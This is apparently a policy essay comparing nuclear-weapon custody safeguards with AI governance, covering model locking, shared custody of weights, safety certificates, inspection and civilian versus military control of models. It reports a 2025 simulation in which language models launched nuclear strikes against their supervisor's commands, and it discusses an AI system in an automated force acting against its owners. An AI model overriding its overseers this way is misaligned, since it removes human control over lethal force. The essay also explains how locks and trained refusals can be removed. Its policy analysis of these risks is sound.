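Chinese companies also build and own their country's leading models, but they have much less room to refuse the state. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work. Since August 2023, rules on generative AI have required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. China's regulators can therefore stop a public release, which Commerce's centre cannot. The rules do not cover models that a developer never offers to the public, and they place no civilian check on the armed forces, which answer to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission.

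Several leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish the weights of many of their models. The Chinese military, like anyone else, can run these models on its own computers without telling the developer. It can do the same with American models whose weights are published. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Llama, a model from the American company Meta, for military use, although Meta's licence prohibited it.

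## Which nuclear safeguards could apply to AI

Many proposals for governing AI borrow from nuclear history. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that each draw on it to recommend something about AI. Hatz sorted them by subject into four groups:

1. early attempts to control a new technology, such as those of the 1940s;
2. strategy between rival powers, including deterrence and arms races;
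3. international bodies and treaties, especially the International Atomic Energy Agency;
4. safety regulation within one country, on the model of nuclear power and aviation.

None of these groups covers how a state divides custody among its own institutions.

The researchers stress several differences between AI and nuclear weapons. AI is software with many uses, built by private companies. It changes faster than nuclear weapons did and is harder to monitor, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about how dangerous it is. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because researchers can borrow concepts from nuclear governance, learn from its failures and show that governments once took radical ideas seriously. One such failure was the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, conclude that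 the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that rivals would reject a similar plan for AI.

Hatz's review left out works that made no recommendation for AI or did not examine a nuclear case in enough depth. This probably excluded some of the sharpest sceptics, so the review is better evidence of how researchers use the analogy than of whether it is sound. The differences between nuclear weapons and AI matter more for some safeguards than for others, because each safeguard relies on a particular feature of the weapon.

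### Dividing a model that can be copied

The removable capsule divided control because the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and the Air Force could not both have it at the same time. But a company that hands over a model's weights can keep its own copy.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can "unrelease" them, as *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) points out. Custody could therefore cover only models whose weights have been kept secret. It would exclude models with published weights, for which Chinese laboratories have become the world's default source, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026).

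In principle, two organisations could share possession of a secret model. A model passes each request through a series of layers, each sending its results to the next. If each organisation kept half the layers on its own computers, neither would have a working model, and either could stop it by disconnecting. But the company that trained the model would already have had all the layers. An inspector could see that a nuclear capsule was in its vault, but could not be sure that nobody had kept a copy of the model.

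The chips that run AI models are easier to divide because they are physical objects. Sastry and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, compare controlling them to controlling uranium, but note that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. One option they suggest is to keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

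If another body held a country's AI chips, the arrangement would resemble the AEC's custody of nuclear capsules, since the user would depend on something it did not hold itself. Patell and Guest admit that a country powerful enough to break its promise might also take back the chips by force. A civilian agency could avoid this problem domestically by running the data centres that the Department of Defense (DoD) used for its most capable models. The agency could cut off the service, but the arrangement would also make DoD depend on communications that an enemy would probably attack.

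### Coded locks for models

"Model locking" is the closest AI proposal to a permissive action link (PAL), the coded lock on a nuclear weapon. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes special chips that would encrypt a model's weights during training. Researchers could still train and test the model, but nobody could run it outside an authorised environment without a key from an oversight body. Auditors would check that high-risk projects used the chips and would watch for unauthorised releases.

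A thief who copied the encrypted weights would get a useless file. But a warhead normally stays locked for its whole life, while a commercial model may answer requests all day. The chips have to decrypt the weights to answer, so the weights are unlocked whenever the model is in use, and a customer can misuse the model without stealing anything. Locking would be most useful for a finished model that nobody had yet cleared for release, the nearest equivalent to a weapon in storage.

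The lock also has to be in place from the start of training, because anyone with an unencrypted copy can ignore it. The hardware may not be ready soon, as Patell and Guest cite an estimate that one family of chip-based controls could take several years to develop. They add that a permissive action link (PAL) restrains individuals but not the armed forces as a whole, and that a state could avoid built-in limits by making new weapons without them. A developer could similarly train a second, unlocked model.

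The strength of a lock as a check depends on who holds the key. American PAL codes come down the same chain of command as the order to fire. Under model locking, a body outside the developer's organisation would hold the key, much as AEC custodians held the capsules. That would be a stronger check than a PAL, but the body would face the same pressure to release the key in advance that the AEC faced to release capsules once commanders feared a surprise attack.

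Hatz reports that the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) compared cases in which the United States did and did not cooperate on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that sharing the more complex safety technologies required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. He draws on these cases to assess proposals for "Permissive Action Links for AI".

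A lock built into chips and the training process would probably be one of the harder technologies to share, because a laboratory might have to reveal how its chips work and how it trains models to explain the lock fully. The United States and China could agree that each should lock its own models but still be unwilling to show each other how.

Some locks respond to physical conditions instead of a code, like the warhead switch that closes only in flight. Patell and Guest discuss a more ambitious version, the "active shield", a weapon that could fire only after an enemy attack. Its owner would have reason to fake an attack, and an enemy to hide a real one. Patell and Guest think a geographical limit might be easier to enforce, because the weapon would only have to detect its own location.

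Patell and Guest also propose writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how an AI model should behave. Developers train the model to follow those documents, but Patell and Guest acknowledge that this sometimes fails. Anyone who holds the weights can also try to train the restriction away, so a trained refusal may prevent ordinary misuse but is a weak safeguard against the organisation that has the model.

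### Designers who can refuse

A designer's safety certificate is valuable only if the designer can withhold it. The directors of the American weapons laboratories have legal protection when they warn the president about a weapon. An AI company can refuse to release a model, but it loses money by doing so. It may also lose a customer, as Anthropic did when it refused DoD's terms in 2026. Congress could give the safety chiefs of AI companies a protected right to report to a regulator, which would help when managers want to release a model against the safety chiefs' advice.

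The certificate also needs a standard. In Hatz's review, Wasil and colleagues propose that developers should have to show that certain risks stay below limits set in advance. The Drell panel wanted the same burden of proof for warheads in 1990. According to *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026), a draft bill that Anthropic supports would have regulators block models that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage. Ackerman considers these thresholds callous. A usable standard needs both a threshold of harm and a limit on the probability of that harm, as the 1968 warhead standards had.

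Proving that a risk is below one in a million, as those standards required, takes a very large number of trials if testing is the only evidence. If a failure happened exactly once in every million trials on average, the chance of seeing none in three million would be:

0.999999³·⁰⁰⁰·⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

An engineer would need about three million trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that a failure rate was below one in a million. Warhead designers avoided needing so many trials by combining two separate switches, each of which only had to meet a much looser limit. AI developers cannot easily divide a model into independent parts. They can readily run millions of tests, but the results apply only to requests like the ones they tested, and a hostile user will look for others.

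A certificate for a model also goes out of date quickly. Kane and Chaudhry argue that "test now, deploy forever" no longer works for generative AI, because these models change constantly and do many different tasks. A warhead design can serve for decades with a yearly assessment, but each new version of a model needs its own tests.

### What an inspector could measure

Inspectors need access to reliable evidence of whether a state is complying. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example from the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads.

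Fujimoto and Benz say that no comparable method can detect whether an AI system will cause harm. Researchers are learning to interpret what happens inside a model, but their methods do not yet give results that all experts would accept. Baker (2023), whom Hatz cites, is more hopeful about inspecting chips. Inspections could reveal how much computing power a country was using for AI, but not what its models could do.

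Inspection inside one country should be easier, because a government can require a company to let inspectors test the model itself. Hatz found that researchers who study domestic regulation were quite optimistic. Several want a single regulator with its own technical experts, and some would inspect development as well as release. Under one proposal, private auditors would review a company's management and security, and a public body would test for dangerous abilities.

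AI inspectors would need a way to enforce their access, which the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has lacked. The law could give them a stronger position than the Board's by delaying a model's release until the company had supplied the required information.

### Torges on the loss of human refusal

These safeguards apply mainly to the model. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Torges (2026) considers what happens when armed forces use AI to command other machines.

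An army carries out a large order, such as taking an island, by breaking it into thousands of smaller ones. People at each level normally obey, but they can question an order, delay it or refuse it if it is clearly illegal. This limits how far a bad order can spread. Torges argues that automation removes this limit one level at a time. Drones are already starting to replace the pilots who fly alongside a lead aircraft. A lead drone can then take over its group's planning, and another AI system could direct several groups.

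In the extreme case, one person would command a fully automated force that carried out every order. Anyone who took over that position would control the whole force. Torges considers three ways this might happen: an enemy could hack the system, an insider could use it for a coup, or an AI system within it could act against its owners. The danger begins before full automation, because each human subordinate removed leaves fewer people in control of a large share of the force. Torges expects militaries to automate anyway, to gain capability at lower cost and to keep up with their rivals.

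A simple example shows what fewer people could mean. Suppose that an illegal order needs the cooperation of every officer in a chain, and that each has a 20 per cent chance of refusing it. The chance that they all obey is:

- with ten officers: 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11
- with two officers: 0.8² = 0.64

As with the two-person rule, this overstates how much safety ten officers provide, because they influence one another. Some forces, such as the Minuteman squadrons, can also launch despite several refusals.

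Torges may also overestimate how much independent judgement people will exercise even while they remain in the chain. The best-known example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a computer's warning of an American missile launch was false and did not report it to his superiors. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) describes Petrov as the kind of person people imagine when they call for a "human in the loop". The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that Petrov had one alarm and time to doubt it. An officer today might face dozens at once, and someone who has to approve a thousand targets in a day is "rubber-stamping" them. If so, armed forces could lose much of the protection Torges describes before they remove anyone from the chain.

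By contrast, the Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that the important choices come when engineers design a system, because a good design applies the rules consistently and human supervision cannot reliably correct for a bad one. This argument is persuasive for mistakes in targeting, but good design offers less protection against a coup, since the person giving illegal orders might also be able to change the design.

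### Three safeguards for an automated force

Torges borrows three kinds of safeguard from nuclear command. The examples below show how each has worked for nuclear weapons and what it might require of an automated force.

| Safeguard | Purpose | Nuclear example | For an automated force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity of command | Make sure the force acts only on genuine orders | Codes that authenticate the president's order | Cryptographic proof of who sent each order; protected communications |
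| Containment | Stop one compromised commander or system from taking over the whole force | Locks that open one group of weapons without opening the rest | Limits on how many units one person or system can direct; different software in different units |
| Soundness of command | Check the order itself | Officers' duty to refuse an illegal order | Approval by two or more people; machines that refuse clearly illegal orders |

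Containment requires a variety of models as well as small commands. If every unit used the same model, one hidden flaw could affect them all. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) describe a similar danger among human commanders, which they call "algorithmic monoculture". Commanders who rely on the same models may lose the differences in judgement that would help some of them notice what the models miss. Using several models would reduce the risk, but DoD would have to test each one and make them work together.

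Commanders have good reasons to accept the first two safeguards, which protect their control from hackers and faulty machines. Soundness of command restricts the commanders themselves, and Torges points out that it usually requires their agreement. American nuclear history supports this, since presidents approved codes and locks for the weapons but kept sole authority to order their use. DoD treated the limits built into Claude as a security risk, which suggests that it would resist similar refusals in autonomous weapons.

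Legislators can sometimes impose restrictions the armed forces would not choose, as Congress did for open-air tests of nerve agents after the sheep deaths in Utah. A similar law for AI could require two officials to approve any large operation by an automated force, except in response to an attack. Such a law would be easier to pass before the armed forces build their plans around a single commander.

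Having machines refuse orders is a riskier check. Refusals offer little protection against an insider who can remove them with a software update, and if the machines had broad discretion to refuse, the government might lose control of its own force. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2025 study in which language models in a simulation sometimes launched nuclear strikes in violation of their supervisor's commands. Newer models have replaced the ones in that study, but the result is a reason to limit machine refusals to narrow cases, such as clearly illegal orders, as Torges suggests. Two human approvers would be a better main check, especially if they also had to approve changes to the machines' rules.

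### Proposals for a government AI project

In its 2024 report to Congress, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire very advanced AI. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the race to develop AI "Manhattan Project 2". In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) cites both as signs of how common the nuclear comparison has become and argues that such analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

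Other proposals would change who owns AI companies. Ackerman wants the government to nationalise them. Senator Bernie Sanders has argued that the government should own half of each large one. Senior Trump administration officials have reportedly held early talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about acquiring shares or sharing profits.

Public ownership would not determine who held the models. If the government owned half a company's shares, the weights could stay on the company's computers. A nationalised laboratory could belong to DoD, the Energy Department or a new civilian agency. A literal "Manhattan Project" for AI would put the Army in charge, as the original did. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is the main American precedent for putting a civilian agency in charge instead.

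If Congress based an AI law on the 1946 Act, it would need to add a rule on who could authorise each new copy of a model, and decide which agency held the original. The president could take back a bomb that he had released to the armed forces. He could also order DoD to return or delete an AI model, but nobody could easily prove that DoD had kept no copies.

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), policy analyst Adam Thierer objects to all public ownership, including minority stakes. He argues that officials would end up choosing which companies and technical approaches to support, which would weaken competition and slow innovation. He prefers taxes and regulations that apply to everyone.

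Supporters of a government project can reply that the Manhattan Project and the weapons laboratories produced major advances under public ownership. But those programmes made a small range of products for one main customer, while AI companies serve much of the economy. Thierer's objection is therefore strong against nationalising the industry but weaker against public custody of a few exceptionally dangerous models, because companies could still compete in everything else.

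### Arguments for a larger military role

The armed forces could help protect advanced models from theft. They have guards, cleared staff and experience of catching spies, but their record is mixed, since Soviet spies got into the Army's own bomb programme. Ord (2022), whom Hatz cites, concludes that even security as strict as that at wartime Los Alamos would let important ideas leak and leave rivals close behind. This matters less for a model's weights, because they are a very large file that security staff can try to keep inside a building.

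Military protection does not require military custody. Soldiers could guard a company's data centre as they once guarded the AEC's bombs. Giving the armed forces their own copy could even increase the risk. If thieves had a 1 per cent chance each year of stealing a model from any one site, and the sites were independent, the chance of losing it from at least one of 20 sites would be:

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

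Military custody would reduce the number of targets only if the company gave up its own copies, and then it could no longer run the model for its customers.

A modern version of the military's 1948 case for unity of command is that a commander who relies on a model in battle needs to know that it will work and that a supplier will not change it. DoD can get much of this assurance by holding its own tested copy and having more than one supplier. It does not need custody of the models that hospitals and banks use. If Torges is right, putting more of an automated force under one commander makes a hack or a coup more dangerous.

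Gibbons makes the strongest case for public accountability by comparing the heads of AI companies to a president with sole authority over nuclear weapons. Individual executives, whom the public did not elect, decide whether to release models that could eventually harm millions of people. Ackerman likewise objects to leaving such power with a few "oligarchs".

This is a good reason to give a public body power over the release of dangerous models, but that body does not have to be the armed forces. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut a commercial reactor without owning or running it. Moving the models to the Department of Defense could also replace one powerful individual with another, since the president commands the armed forces. Gibbons notes that most Americans are uncomfortable with one person having sole authority over nuclear weapons.

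### Arguments against it

Military custody would probably make advanced AI more secret. DoD protects its most sensitive technology in special access programmes. Patell and Guest explain that the secretary of defense can "waive" normal reporting for some of them and inform only the leaders and a few staff of the relevant congressional committees. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can limit notice of a covert action abroad to eight congressional leaders. Patell and Guest suggest barring waived status for programmes derived from AI.

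Companies also keep secrets, and Congress cannot count on a private laboratory to disclose them, whereas DoD must tell at least a few legislators about its secret programmes. But customers and outside researchers can find faults in a commercial model by using it. Because they cannot use a classified model, the few people allowed to test it need more independence and more time.

DoD's recent record gives some reason to doubt that they would have either. Kane and Chaudhry found that when DoD increased the number of AI suppliers for its most secret networks, it did not add enough testing facilities, staff or lawyers to match. Defenders of a military role can answer that Congress could require tests and have another department certify the models, as it does with warheads. This would be a serious safeguard, but Congress would have to let the reviewers delay deployment beyond DoD's 30-day deadline.

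The most serious objection is that military custody could help someone seize power. Torges's insider would need far fewer accomplices if machines had replaced most of the people who might refuse. The danger remains if companies keep the models. *AI Emergency Preparedness* considers a company whose AI is so good at persuasion or at designing new weapons that it could undermine the government's authority.

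A president or general already commands an armed force, while a company would have to turn its model into power over people or weapons. It is therefore especially risky to give one person control of advanced models, autonomous weapons and the right to change their software. A civilian agency could control updates to the military's models, so that anyone planning a coup would need help from people outside the chain of command. But the agency could delay an urgent repair during a war, so the armed forces would need a way to switch off a faulty model without the agency's permission.
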